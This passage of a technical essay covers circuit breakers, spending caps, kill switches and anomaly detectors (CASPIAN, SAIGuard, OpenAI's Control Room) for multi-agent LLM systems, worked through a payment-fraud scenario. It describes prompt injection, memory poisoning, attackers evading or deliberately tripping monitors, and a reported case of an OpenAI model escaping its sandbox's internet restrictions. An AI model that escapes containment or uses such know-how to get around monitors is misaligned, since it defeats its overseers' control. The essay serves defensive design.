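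The condition must also cover the feature that makes a request harmful. Anthropic learned this from its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, which could contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The filter allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic then added a check that the request carried the credential issued for that session. An attacker's account could not pass this check.

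For payments, the important features are the amount and the destination. The gateway should read both from the request it is about to forward, not from the Payments agent's description, which a compromised agent could falsify. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC (2026)*, a design for agents that run calculations on supercomputers, has a similar rule that sites should recompute every result from the program's own output rather than accept the agent's report.

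#### State that no agent can write

A breaker is only as secure as the record of whether it is open. AWS recommends keeping that record in a fast data store that every agent can read, which helps agents avoid a service that is already down. For a security breaker, the company must also make sure that no agent can write to the store. In AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern*, administrators can force a breaker open or closed by editing the expiry time in a database table, and an attacker with permission to edit that table could do the same.

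Read access to the breaker also matters, because an agent that can read the running total can calculate exactly how much more it can send before the breaker trips. Agents may still need to know that payments are on hold, so the company can publish the breaker's state to them and show the counts only to staff.

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations (2026)* applies this separation across a whole system. Its specialist agents have separate instructions but never own storage, policy enforcement or audit. Similarly, the invoice company would run the breaker under an account that none of its four agents can use.

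#### A position that every payment must pass

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) starts from the fact that a control can evaluate only the actions that pass through it. Brooker addresses this by making the gateway the agent's only way out, with the surrounding network blocking traffic to every other destination. The company also has to keep the bank key at the gateway, or have the bank accept it only from there, so that a stolen copy is useless elsewhere.

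*Subjects, Not Authors (2026)* cites a test that compares instructions with enforcement. When only the prompt restricted what agents could do, the rate of unauthorised tool calls was between 48.5% and 68.5%. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt reduced it to between 4% and 37%. When a proxy removed forbidden tools from the agents' list, the rate was 0%. The first two results show how unreliable written instructions are as a barrier. The proxy's design nearly guarantees the 0%, which doesn't cover misuse of permitted tools, the way a thief would use the Payments agent.

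#### No automatic reset on the agent's evidence

The half-open state becomes dangerous when the fault is an attacker. Suppose the company adds AWS's 30-second trial to its rule that the sixth request in ten minutes trips the breaker. A thief sends five payments in the first 12 seconds, and a sixth request trips the breaker at 15 seconds. At 45 seconds, the breaker admits another payment as a trial. The bank accepts it, so the breaker closes and clears its counts. If the trial counts as the first of the next five payments, the thief gets 25,000 euros every 45 seconds and empties the 1-million-euro account in about half an hour. If the breaker had stayed open after the first trip, the loss would have been 25,000 euros.

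The trial payment is itself a theft, and its success doesn't show whether the thief is gone, because the bank would have accepted it either way. An agent's health check has the same defect. AWS recommends one for every agent, to verify that the services it depends on are available, but a compromised agent can pass such a check.

Ordinary software already has a suitable alternative. Polly, a library for .NET programs, has a fourth state called "Isolated", in which the breaker stays open until someone closes it manually. The company's staff would still need to decide what evidence justifies closing it.

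#### The payment breaker in code

A security breaker for the invoice company could treat a bank account as new if it was not in the supplier records 30 days ago. Anyone diverting money would usually need such an account. The company sets a limit of 25,000 euros a day on all payments to new accounts combined:

```
on each payment request:
    if state is OPEN, or amount > 5,000 euros:
        refuse

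    if the destination is a new account:
        if today's total to new accounts + amount > 25,000:
            state = OPEN; alert staff; refuse
        add the amount to today's total

    send the payment to the bank

on a request to reset the breaker:
    accept it only from authorised staff
```

The code has no half-open state. It also adds the payment to the total before sending it, whereas an ordinary breaker updates its counts after the reply arrives. If the bank's reply gets lost, the money still counts towards the limit.

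The gateway must check and update the payment total in a single step, even if that slows payments slightly. Otherwise, if the total stands at 20,000 euros and two requests for 5,000 arrive together, each could pass the check before the other is counted, and the total would reach 30,000. This departs from Microsoft's advice that a breaker should not make concurrent requests wait for one another.

An attacker who knows the limit can still take 25,000 euros a day and would need 40 days to empty the account. That is a large loss, but the company would have weeks to notice the theft instead of the six and a half hours it had under the earlier rule. A lower limit would reduce the loss but hold up more genuine payments to new suppliers. Budzyn and colleagues see the same trade-off in agent workflows, where spending limits that are too strict can disrupt legitimate work. The choice of limit depends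 on how often the breaker will be wrong.

### How much should one breaker stop?

A breaker's scope is the set of actions it blocks when it trips. The company could choose from at least five.

| Scope | What stops | What keeps running | What an attacker may still have |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool: payments | Every payment through the gateway | Email, planning, changes to supplier records | Control of the Planner, and through it the supplier records |
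| One agent: Records | Everything the Records agent does | Email, planning, payments | Bank details already changed, which divert later payments |
| One credential: the payment key | Every request that uses the key, including a thief's | Email, planning, changes to supplier records | Any other stolen key |
| One message link: Reader to Planner | New messages from the Reader | Work the Planner has already received | A Planner that is already compromised |
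| The whole system | All four agents | Nothing | A stolen key that works directly at the bank |

What a circuit breaker should cut off depends on where the attacker is. If a thief has copied the payment key, shutting down the Payments agent's program won't stop the thief, who can use the key without it. Blocking the key stops both the thief and the agent from making payments. If a malicious email has just arrived, cutting the link between the Reader and the Planner may be enough, and the company can keep paying invoices it has already checked. Ten minutes later, that cut may be too late because the Planner may already be compromised.

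When the breaker trips, nobody may know where in the system the attacker is, and this is often the case. A breaker on the payment tool is then the safest narrow choice, because it blocks every payment that goes through the gateway, whether the attacker is using a stolen key, a compromised Planner or altered bank details. It does not stop the attacker from reading or corrupting the supplier records.

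Blocking a shared credential can cut off more than intended. If all four agents shared one key, blocking it would stop the whole company's invoice processing. Claude Cowork avoids this problem by giving each session its own limited token, which can expire or be invalidated without affecting the user's own credentials. Budzyn and colleagues propose a registry that can revoke all of one agent's credentials at once, which combines several narrow cuts into one that isolates that agent.

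Breakers can also sit in a central service that assigns work to others. Slack put its breakers in the service that coordinates its software builds and releases, where they could delay or drop requests to overloaded internal systems. Similarly, the invoice company could put a breaker on the service that passes tasks from the Planner to the other agents. One switch could then stop all new assignments, but it would not stop a thief who sends requests straight to the payment gateway.

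### Brooker's objection

Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, argues that breakers can make a failure worse because they "are designed to turn partial failures into complete failures." His example is a database split into three parts by the first letter of each customer's name: A–H, I–R and S–Z. Everyone named Aaron tries to sign up for an event called AaronCon, which overloads the A–H part. If the breaker treats the whole database as down, Jane and Tracy lose service even though their parts still work. If it doesn't, the breaker has no effect.

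AWS's 50% threshold can produce both outcomes. If the A–H part receives 60% of all requests and 90% of those fail, the overall error rate is 54%. The breaker trips and cuts off the 46% of requests that were succeeding. If the A–H part receives a third of requests and all fail, the overall error rate is 33%, and the breaker stays closed while a third of the customers get nothing.

Meiklejohn and colleagues describe an outage at the audiobook company Audible, between 2017 and 2018, that began with missing data for one audiobook. The app and its users both retried the failed request, and because the book was popular, the extra requests overwhelmed the system. A breaker limited to that book could have stopped the retries, but one covering all audiobook requests would itself have caused an outage by blocking requests for every other book too.

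The obvious fix is to give each breaker a narrower scope. Microsoft warns against using one breaker for several independent parts of a data store, and DoorDash, the food delivery company where Meiklejohn and colleagues studied the problem, keeps separate failure counts for each operation of a service. Brooker doubts that this always works, because the caller usually doesn't know how the service is divided and can't predict which requests will fail. But each request to a payment gateway contains a destination account, so the gateway can keep a separate count for each supplier without guessing how the bank organises its computers.

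But narrow scopes require more work. Meiklejohn and colleagues show that with some common libraries, developers must write a separate wrapper for every operation that needs its own breaker, and so duplicate code they would normally share. Each breaker also has less data. If the company's 20 payments a minute are spread evenly across 400 active suppliers, each supplier receives one payment every 20 minutes. A 60-second error rate for a single supplier would almost always be based on one payment or none.

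An attacker adds a further problem, because the parts of a compromised payment system that still work may just be the ones the attacker hasn't used yet, whereas in Brooker's overloaded database they are healthy. Suppose the company gives each supplier its own breaker with a limit of 5,000 euros a day. An attacker who has changed the bank details of 200 suppliers can send one 5,000-euro payment to each and take 1 million euros in ten minutes without tripping any breaker. The company therefore also needs a wider limit, such as the 25,000-euro limit on all new accounts combined.

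That wider breaker brings back Brooker's problem, which an attacker can exploit by tripping the breaker on purpose. The company can reduce the harm by limiting what a trip blocks. In the code above, a trip stops every payment. The company could instead block only payments to new accounts and keep paying accounts that have been in the records for more than 30 days. Most suppliers would then be paid on time, and an attacker who tripped the breaker would delay only those who had recently joined or changed banks. To do this, the gateway would need its own history of the supplier records, stored where the Records agent could not alter it.

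## What should make a breaker trip, and how often will it be wrong?

The payment breaker in the code above trips when payments to new accounts would exceed 25,000 euros in a day. This is a fixed rule, so anyone who knows today's total and the next request can work out whether the breaker will trip. A breaker can also rely on a statistical model or an LLM to estimate whether the agents are acting abnormally. This kind of breaker may catch an attack that breaks no written rule, but nobody can predict exactly which requests it will stop.

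### Fixed rules and judgements of behaviour

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Cost of a false trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action: the Reader requests a payment | Every such attempt, at the first request | Misuse of actions an agent is allowed to take | Very low, since the Reader has no reason to pay anyone |
| Spending total: more than €25,000 a day to new accounts | Fast theft in many small payments | Theft that stays below the total | New suppliers wait on a busy day |
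| New destination: an account added in the last 30 days | The first payment to a thief's new account | Payments to an account the thief added earlier | Every new supplier waits |
| Judgement of behaviour: an unusual pattern of messages | Some attacks that break no written rule | Attacks that resemble ordinary work | Healthy agents stop, for reasons staff may struggle to explain |

A forbidden action is the best reason for an automatic stop. If the Reader requests a payment, it is either compromised or badly misconfigured, and the company should cut it off either way. But a thief would rather use the Payments agent, which is allowed to make payments, so the company also needs rules about amounts and destinations, and these will sometimes block legitimate requests.

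Some rules for interrupting agents don't help against attackers. *Learn then Bet* (2026) gives examples such as interrupting after three failed tool calls in a row, or after at least 120 tool calls together with more than 20,000 tokens of output. A thief with a stolen payment key causes no failed calls and generates no tokens, so neither rule would apply.

Even a simple rule can often be wrong, depending on its threshold. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a rule that interrupts a coding agent when it gets stuck in a loop. With the threshold high enough to avoid all false alarms, the rule caught only 11.3% of failing runs, which were ordinary failures rather than attacks. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a result in which monitors that check recorded runs against formally stated rules caught most attacks but also fired on 29.3% of harmless runs.

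*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a choice between rules that offer formal guarantees but cover few new kinds of failure, and monitoring agents that have the same weaknesses as the agents they supervise. Two recent systems try to avoid both problems by using statistics on the traffic between agents.

### CASPIAN

*CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, May 2026) measures how strongly agents influence one another. It turns the logs into events, each with a source agent, a target agent and one of four channels: messages, shared memory, tools, and runtime behaviour such as delays and errors. For each pair of agents and each channel, it estimates how much the source's activity explains what the target does, beyond what the target's own history predicts.

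These scores form a matrix with a row for each source and a column for each target. CASPIAN computes the matrix's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strengths of the two strongest patterns of influence, and then the gap between them, g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁. The gap shrinks as the second pattern gets closer in strength to the first, which Venkatesh and colleagues interpret as agents becoming locked together.

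CASPIAN issues an early warning when λ₁ and λ₁ + λ₂ both rise and the gap, g, shrinks. For example, if λ₁ goes from 1.0 to 1.2 in one turn and λ₂ from 0.4 to 0.9, the sum rises from 1.4 to 2.1 and the gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.25, which triggers a warning. CASPIAN declares an attack immediately if there is also a strong enough path between agents and either an abrupt change of pattern or influence spread over several channels. Otherwise it waits 1/g turns, here four, and declares an attack if the warning holds for at least half of them and either the abrupt change or the spread of influence has appeared.

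As printed, the test for an abrupt change adds nothing to the warning. The test is whether the relative change in λ₂/λ₁ is larger than the change in the gap. In the example, the relative change is 0.35/0.4 = 0.875, and the gap changes by 0.35. Because λ₂/λ₁ starts below 1, the relative change is always larger when the gap shrinks. An immediate alert is therefore based on less evidence than the description suggests.

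Venkatesh and colleagues ran 558 attack scenarios and 169 harmless ones in each of four agent frameworks, for 2,908 runs. The attacks manipulated agents' intentions through messages, spread through tools and memory, or made several agents fail together. The main tests used GPT-5.4, and further tests used five other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Qwen3-8B.

At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of harmless runs, CASPIAN detected 79.0% of attacks. In the AutoGen framework it detected 86.8%, compared with 71.3% for an LLM that read each whole run afterwards and 64.5% for the best competing method that analysed the graph of agents. The results for another framework, LLM Debate, are somewhat inconsistent. The comparison with other methods gives a detection rate of 84.2%, but the breakdown by type of attack shows no rate above 76.1% for that framework.

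A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for an automatic stop. If the invoice company handled 1,000 invoices a day, each as a separate run, it would get about 50 false alarms daily. The 5% rate also applies to a score calculated from each complete run, but a breaker must stop a run before it finishes, so it would have to use CASPIAN's live alert. That alert caught 74.3% of attacks within five turns, but Venkatesh and colleagues do not report how often it is false.

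CASPIAN's calculation adds less than 1% to the time each turn takes, but waiting for evidence takes much longer. In successful attacks, a turn lasted about 19 seconds on one benchmark and 30 on the other, so five turns took roughly one and a half to two and a half minutes. The Payments agent, at its full rate, could send about 160,000 to 250,000 euros in that time. CASPIAN is therefore too slow to replace a limit at the gateway, though it could warn staff about an attack the limit doesn't cover.

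CASPIAN also tries to identify the agent where the attack began. It was right in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on the framework and benchmark, so a breaker that automatically isolated the named agent would have cut off the wrong one in 14% to 27% of cases. Venkatesh and colleagues did not test isolation, or attackers who adapt to the monitor. Their system needs detailed logs, since its detection rate fell from 79.0% to 61.2% when it had only the messages.

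### SAIGuard

*SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) examines each message before its recipient acts on it. It represents the agents as a graph and encodes each agent's role, memory, tools and history as a list of numbers. It then adds the new message to the recipient's numbers and uses a small neural network to estimate how the effect would spread to neighbouring agents. No agent has to run during this simulation.

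SAIGuard trains another network, using only harmless runs, to reconstruct the simulated state. This network should reconstruct familiar traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly, so SAIGuard treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of attack. It sets the threshold at the median error on harmless runs plus 3 × 1.4826 times the errors' median distance from that median. If the median were 0.10 and the median distance 0.02, the threshold would be about 0.19.

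SAIGuard checks the error for each agent and for the system as a whole. In a pilot test with six agents, an attack through one agent's tool changed no agent's state by more than 3.00%, but changed the combined state by 51.78%. A monitor that checked agents only one at a time could easily miss such an attack.

SAIGuard blocks any outside message it flags, but when it flags a message between agents, it deletes the message and asks the sender to write a new one. Asking for a new message makes sense if someone altered the original in transit, but a compromised sender could produce another malicious message.

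Shi and colleagues tested groups of eight agents in four network layouts. Most ran GPT-4o-mini, but some tests used two versions of DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model. The attacks were prompt injection, malicious tool results, poisoned memory and tampering with messages between agents. On average, attacks succeeded 34.6% of the time without a defence, 16.5% with the best competing defence and 5.4% with SAIGuard.

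On the memory-poisoning data, 98.4% of the messages SAIGuard flagged were malicious, and it caught 99.0% of the malicious ones. The first figure depends on how common attacks are in the test, so it doesn't show how often an automatic stop would be wrong in a real system. Shi and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless messages that are flagged. If half the test messages were malicious, that rate would be about 1.7%, and in a real system with far fewer attacks, most of the alarms would be false. They also don't report how long the check takes, and every message has to wait for it.

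### What isolating an agent costs

Shi and colleagues designed SAIGuard to act on messages because they think isolating agents disrupts useful work. As evidence, they report that groups under attack completed 89.8% of tasks correctly with SAIGuard and 80.1% with the best alternative, which isolates suspicious agents. But the alternative also let through three times as many attacks. A successful attack can itself make an answer wrong, so the difference of almost ten percentage points doesn't measure how much isolation disrupts work.

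The tests with altered messages offer a fairer comparison, because several defences stopped nearly all of those attacks. SAIGuard's accuracy was 89.0%, and two rivals that isolate agents reached 88.1% and 87.0%, so isolation seems to have lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points. However, each group in those tests had eight agents and counted as correct if at least half gave the right answer, so it could lose one agent without much harm. The invoice company has only one Payments agent, so isolating it stops every payment. Neither study measures how much work a system loses when a false alarm isolates a healthy agent and nobody is attacking.

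### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the invoice company's agents make 100,000 tool calls a day, 20 of them malicious. A detector catches 95% of malicious calls and falsely flags 1% of harmless ones.

| | Calls | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Harmless | 99,980 | about 1,000 | about 98,980 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 1,019 | about 98,981 |

Only 19 of the 1,019 alarms are real, or about 1.9%. People who hear that the detector catches 95% of attacks may assume that 95% of its alarms are real. This is the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare attacks are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) examined this problem in ordinary computer networks and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in a detector's performance.

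The invoice company's numbers support his point. A detector that caught every malicious call would raise one more real alarm a day, but it would still raise the 1,000 false ones. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.02%.

Stopping all payments at every alarm would be unworkable, because alarms would come every 85 seconds on average and the company would hardly pay anyone. If each false stop cost 2,000 euros in late fees and staff time, false stops would cost 2 million euros a day. The company would lose only 100,000 euros to the 20 malicious calls, even if all of them were payments of the maximum 5,000 euros.

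A narrower response, such as holding only the flagged payment for a few minutes while the gateway runs another check, can still be worthwhile. If each unnecessary hold cost one euro, the 1,000 false alarms would cost 1,000 euros a day, less than the loss from a single false payment. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly treats acting on every alarm as too costly and ignoring alarms as pointless, and proposes policies based on waiting times.

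Staff could also check the flagged calls. At two minutes each, checking 1,019 alarms a day would take 34 hours and require five full-time staff. If one alarm in ten concerned a payment and staff checked only those, the work would take about three and a half hours. UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection* lecture warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore a detector or switch it off, so the company should keep the number of alarms low.

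A burst of alarms is better evidence of an attack than a single alarm. If false alarms are independent and evenly spread over the day, about seven occur in any ten minutes. A breaker that tripped at 20 alarms within ten minutes would then trip falsely only about twice a year. If an attacker made all 20 malicious calls within ten minutes, the count would usually reach about 26, and a full stop might be justified. In practice, though, false alarms also come in bursts, for instance when invoices pile up at the end of the month. An attacker who spread the calls over the whole day would add less than one alarm an hour, too few to notice.

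### Detecting an attack and stopping it

A correct alarm stops an attack only if some part of the system acts on it. Suppose a detector recognises an attack with probability 0.9, but the system blocks only half of the attacks it detects. The chance of stopping an attack is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A perfect detector would raise that to only 0.5, whereas blocking every detected attack would raise it to 0.9.

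In the September preprint *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Wang (2026) uses the term "enforcement gap" for the missing connection between detecting an attack and halting the software. Detection probability is the chance that a check flags an attack, and enforcement probability is the chance that the software halts after a flag. Wang studied agents that write, criticise and revise a plan. In all five frameworks tested, the criticism was only advice by default, so the software could record a warning that a step was dangerous and then carry it out.

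In the main experiment, Wang inserted a malicious step into the agents' plans and put it back after each revision. The same model did the checking throughout, and the only change was whether a warning stopped the run. Attacks succeeded in 48.3% of 203 runs when the software ignored warnings and in 10.8% of 194 runs when it stopped on them. On harmless tasks, warnings mistakenly stopped 4 of 250 runs (1.6%).

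The comparison supports the basic point, but Wang's claim that enforcement was originally "effectively zero" is doubtful. Wang estimates detection at 0.71, and in Wang's formula the share of attacks that succeed is at least 1 − detection × enforcement. A success rate of 48.3% would therefore require enforcement of at least 0.517/0.71, or about 0.73. The success rate with enforcement switched on doesn't fit the formula either, because it is below the 29% minimum that detection of 0.71 implies. Some attacks probably failed for reasons the formula leaves out, such as an agent abandoning its task.

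The attacker in this experiment was also unusually powerful because it could rewrite the plan directly. When the malicious instructions arrived in a tool's output instead, attacks succeeded only 1.8% of the time without enforcement and 0.9% with it. A stranger who emails the invoice company is closer to this weaker attacker, so the much larger improvement in the main experiment is not a reliable estimate of what the company would gain.

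Software must also be able to read the verdicts. One model, Grok-4, often wrote criticism too vague for the software to extract a clear warning. On tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks on it still succeeded 47.3% of the time with enforcement on. Wang then trained a small model to interpret vague verdicts. In a test on such verdicts, attacks succeeded 0.71% of the time with this model and 15.0% with keyword rules, but for one type of verdict the model halted every harmless task. A simpler design would have the detector return one of a few fixed codes, with a rule at the gateway for each code and for a missing reply.

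Reliably acting on a detector's verdict can still do harm if the action isn't worth taking. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors that decide when to interrupt a robot. Across 15 combinations of monitor and test setting, the monitors passed 61 of 75 checks of how well and how early they predicted failure. But interrupting the robot was not better than never interrupting it in any of the 15 combinations, and it was better than raising the same number of alarms at random in only five. The study involved robot failures rather than attacks, but the same comparison would be useful for the invoice company. Before connecting a detector to the payment breaker, the company could replay a month of traffic and compare the losses prevented with the cost of the payments delayed.

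### Attackers who trip breakers on purpose

An attacker may trip a breaker just to stop the company's payments, like the competitor who arranges six suspicious requests. The attacker might also cause so many false alarms that staff raise the threshold, then begin the real theft. Breakers with fixed rules are easier to trip on purpose if the attacker knows the rules. Breakers based on judgements of behaviour are less predictable, but a stranger may be able to trip them just by sending strange emails.

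Limiting what each breaker can stop is the most dependable remedy, because it limits the harm whatever caused the trip. If a suspicious invoice can hold only its own payment, an attacker who sends 50 of them delays 50 payments that the company never wanted to make. Narrow scope also helps with the systems that do the checking. *From Shield to Target* (2026) found that an attack on an LLM guardrail shared by several agents can also deprive the other agents of service. The company still needs its wider limit on all new accounts, though, and an attacker might trip it.

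The company could reduce false trips of that wider breaker by requiring two detectors to flag the same call. Suppose each detector catches 95% of malicious calls and falsely flags 1% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, both flag about 18 of the 20 malicious calls and only 10 harmless ones, so almost two thirds of the joint alarms are real. The pair misses about one more malicious call a day than one detector alone. But if each detector also flags half of the harmless calls that the other flags, there are still 500 false alarms.

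Buying the detectors from different companies doesn't guarantee independence. When Wang compared ways of checking plans with enforcement switched on, attacks succeeded 10.3% of the time if a model from another company did the checking and 4.5% if the model checked its own plan. Comparing the plan with a clean version, in addition to the self-check, reduced the rate to 1.1%. The comparison covered only 338 runs, and an attacker who could try eight versions of each attack got past the best defence more than half the time. Still, the results suggest combining different kinds of evidence, such as a judgement of the messages and the payment total at the gateway, because an attacker who controls only the text of an email would find it harder to produce both signals.

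The company can also limit who can cause a trip. An email from an unknown sender could lead to a hold on the invoice it contains, but never to a general stop. Only events at the gateway, such as payment requests made with a valid key, would count towards a general stop. The company could also set the breaker to trip only after suspicious requests involving at least three suppliers, so that one dishonest supplier couldn't stop everyone's payments. An attacker with several supplier accounts could still trip it, and a thief who used only one or two suppliers would have more time to steal.

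For that reason, the requirement should apply only to uncertain signals. Reaching the 25,000-euro limit should trip the breaker regardless of who is responsible, because ignoring the limit could cost far more than delaying payments to new accounts. An attacker with the payment key could still trip the breaker every day, but would have to send requests through the gateway each time, and the company could end the disruption by replacing the key.

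## What has to be cut off, and how fast can it be done?

Replacing a stolen key closes one of an attacker's routes into an agent system, but the attacker usually has others. Defenders can separately cut off an agent's model, tools, credentials and network connection, shut down its running program, and stop the messages and tasks it has already sent, but each of these steps leaves something running.

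| What the company cuts | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | New decisions by the agent's model | Scripts the agent has already started, and a thief using a stolen key |
| Tool calls at the gateway | Every action that passes through the gateway | The model, which can still read, plan and message other agents |
| A credential | New logins with that credential | Connections already open, and other credentials |
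| Network access | Traffic to and from the agent's computer | Programs on that computer, and tasks already sent elsewhere |
| The running process | The agent's program | Other copies, programs it started separately, and an automatic restart |
| Messages to other agents | New instructions from the agent | Instructions already delivered or saved in shared memory |
| Queued work | Tasks waiting to run | Tasks that an outside system has already accepted |

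Queued work is the easiest of these to forget. Suppose the Planner approves 60 false payments before the company isolates it. The Payments agent, which is not compromised, will still make them all in three minutes, at a cost of up to 300,000 euros. The company should hold the queue rather than delete it, because some of the payments may be genuine. If the bank has already accepted a payment for tomorrow, the gateway can no longer block it, and someone has to ask the bank to cancel it.

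Cutting network access usually disconnects a whole computer, so healthy agents on the same machine lose their connections too, and investigators may lose remote access to the evidence.

### Revoked credentials and open connections

Revoking a credential often blocks new logins without ending connections that are already open. When two programs connect securely, they begin with a handshake, in which each checks the other's certificate (a digital document that ties an encryption key to a name). They usually don't check the certificates again while the connection stays open.

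Budzyn and colleagues describe agents with short-lived certificates that renew automatically. Once the operator revokes an agent's identity, the renewals stop and later handshakes fail. Revocation takes effect immediately only if the program at the other end looks up the agent's status in a registry when it checks the certificate.

Suppose the Payments agent receives a one-hour certificate at 9:00, and the company revokes the agent's identity at 9:10. If the payment gateway checks only the expiry date, an attacker can open new connections until 10:00, and a connection opened at 9:59 may last for hours. If the gateway also checks the registry at each handshake, it refuses new connections from 9:10, but a connection opened at 9:05 stays open.

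Shorter certificate lifetimes help only with new connections, and even a five-minute certificate could give an attacker time to send 500,000 euros. The gateway can deal with both problems by checking the registry before every payment, or by closing all of an agent's connections as soon as the company revokes the agent's identity. At 20 payments a minute, checking each one adds little load. With these checks, though, the gateway would have to fail closed, blocking payments whenever the registry stopped responding.

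In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends time-limited credentials so that agents don't "operate in perpetuity". Expiry can cut off a compromised agent even when nobody has noticed the compromise. This works only if the credential ends with the task, because a compromised agent that can renew its own credential will do so.

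### Where the time goes

The time to containment has four parts:

1. Detection lasts from the first harmful action until a rule, a monitor or a person notices it.
2. Decision lasts until someone, or an automatic rule, orders a stop.
3. Propagation lasts until the order reaches every enforcement point.
4. Completion lasts until actions already in flight have finished.

Suppose a thief starts sending payments of 5,000 euros at the full rate of one every three seconds, and the company takes 60 seconds to detect this and 30 seconds to stop it. The decision to stop might be automatic and instant, but the command then takes 25 seconds to propagate and the last payments take five seconds to finish. In those 90 seconds, the thief makes 30 payments and takes 150,000 euros.

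Halving the detection time would prevent ten payments and save 50,000 euros, while halving the other 30 seconds would save 25,000. If a person had to approve the stop and took ten minutes to answer, the thief could make another 200 payments, more than enough to empty the company's 1-million-euro account. The first stop therefore has to be automatic for fast, irreversible actions.

Deciding whether to stop a system can delay the shutdown, even at a company that expects trouble. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, an OpenAI research model got around the internet restrictions of its training sandbox in September 2026 and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which OpenAI said led to "confusion around whether it should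 have been stopped". Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI already had deadlines for such cases. In August, TechSpot reported that the company aimed to alert its safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. OpenAI expected those teams to pause the activity if they could not conclusively rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default, but the September run continued for much longer than these deadlines allowed, so a written deadline is weak protection unless software enforces it when nobody acts.

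### Hard caps

A hard cap is a fixed limit on how much of an action the gateway allows in a given period. Unlike a circuit breaker, it refuses only the excess and lets requests through again once the period has passed. It also doesn't need to detect an attack.

Suppose the gateway allows at most 25,000 euros of payments in any ten minutes. In the 90 seconds of the earlier example, the thief makes five payments instead of 30. The loss stays at 25,000 euros whether the breaker trips after 90 seconds or nine minutes. But if nobody stops the thief, the cap allows another five payments in the next ten minutes.

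| Time until the last payment | Maximum loss without a cap | Maximum loss with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | €150,000 | €25,000 |
| 9 minutes | €900,000 | €25,000 |
| 45 minutes | €1,000,000 | €125,000 |
| 2.5 hours | €1,000,000 | €375,000 |

The cap limits the loss in each period, and the breaker ends the attack after fewer periods. Even with the cap, an attack as long as OpenAI's September run would cost the company 375,000 euros, so it still needs a way to stop the attack sooner. Without the cap, the company would lose the whole account in ten minutes, so the breaker would have to trip before then to save any of the money.

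Each time a new request arrives, the gateway has to add up the payments of the previous ten minutes. If it instead reset the count at 9:10, 9:20 and so on, a thief could send five payments just before 9:10 and five just after, and take 50,000 euros in under a minute. The gateway should also apply one cap to the whole bank account, because with separate caps for each agent or key, a thief who controlled several could take the maximum through each.

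A cap can delay genuine payments even when nobody is attacking. If the company pays 1,000 invoices averaging 1,000 euros over an eight-hour day, it spends about 20,800 euros every ten minutes, just below the cap. Higher spending at the end of the month would exceed it. The company could raise the cap in advance for those days, as long as no agent could raise it.

Similar limits work for actions that don't involve money. If the Records agent normally changes 50 supplier records a day, a daily cap of 100 changes would limit a day's damage to 100 of the 40,000 records. A cap on the number of records an agent can read would also slow the theft of bank details, but it wouldn't recover details already stolen, and it would barely hinder an attacker who wanted only one particular supplier's details.

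### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a system that deals mainly with propagation. *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job using a model and can stop any of them. OpenAI claims model output halts within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a system in which a researcher's job first gets a unique ID from Control Room. The job sends this ID with every request to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room, and the engine then refuses the job's next request.

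OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research code is spread across many teams and changes often, whereas all the jobs run on a few shared engines.

The 35-second delay comes from a cache, which stores recent answers so that the engines don't have to check every request with Control Room. An engine can therefore keep using an "allowed" answer for a short time after it is out of date. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. At the invoice company, a 35-second delay would let through 11 or 12 payments, worth up to 60,000 euros, so the company would do better without a cache. It makes few enough payments for that to be practical, but OpenAI has to handle far more requests.

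The 35 seconds start when a person or a monitor orders a stop, so they don't include the time taken to detect the problem and decide to act. If the alert and the review each took the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allowed in August, the stop itself would account for about 1% of the total time. The decision may now be much faster in some cases. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a second model monitors the training of every frontier model and can order a stop itself. The monitor then determines both how quickly the stop happens and how many healthy jobs are interrupted by mistake.

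Control Room fails closed, so if it goes down, the engines refuse all requests. The Insider reports that this already applied to research on frontier models and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. A single fault in Control Room could then halt all of OpenAI's research with models. That is acceptable for research, which can wait, but a hospital or an emergency service might choose differently. The Insider also reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside Control Room. These checks are essential because Control Room cannot stop a job that runs without requesting its permission.

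CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that a stopped job may keep running without its model. A script the model wrote earlier could therefore still be active. CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures for how often it has stopped jobs or how many stops were false alarms. The 35-second figure is therefore OpenAI's own. The design is still sound because it doesn't rely on the suspect job to stop itself.

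### Commercial controls

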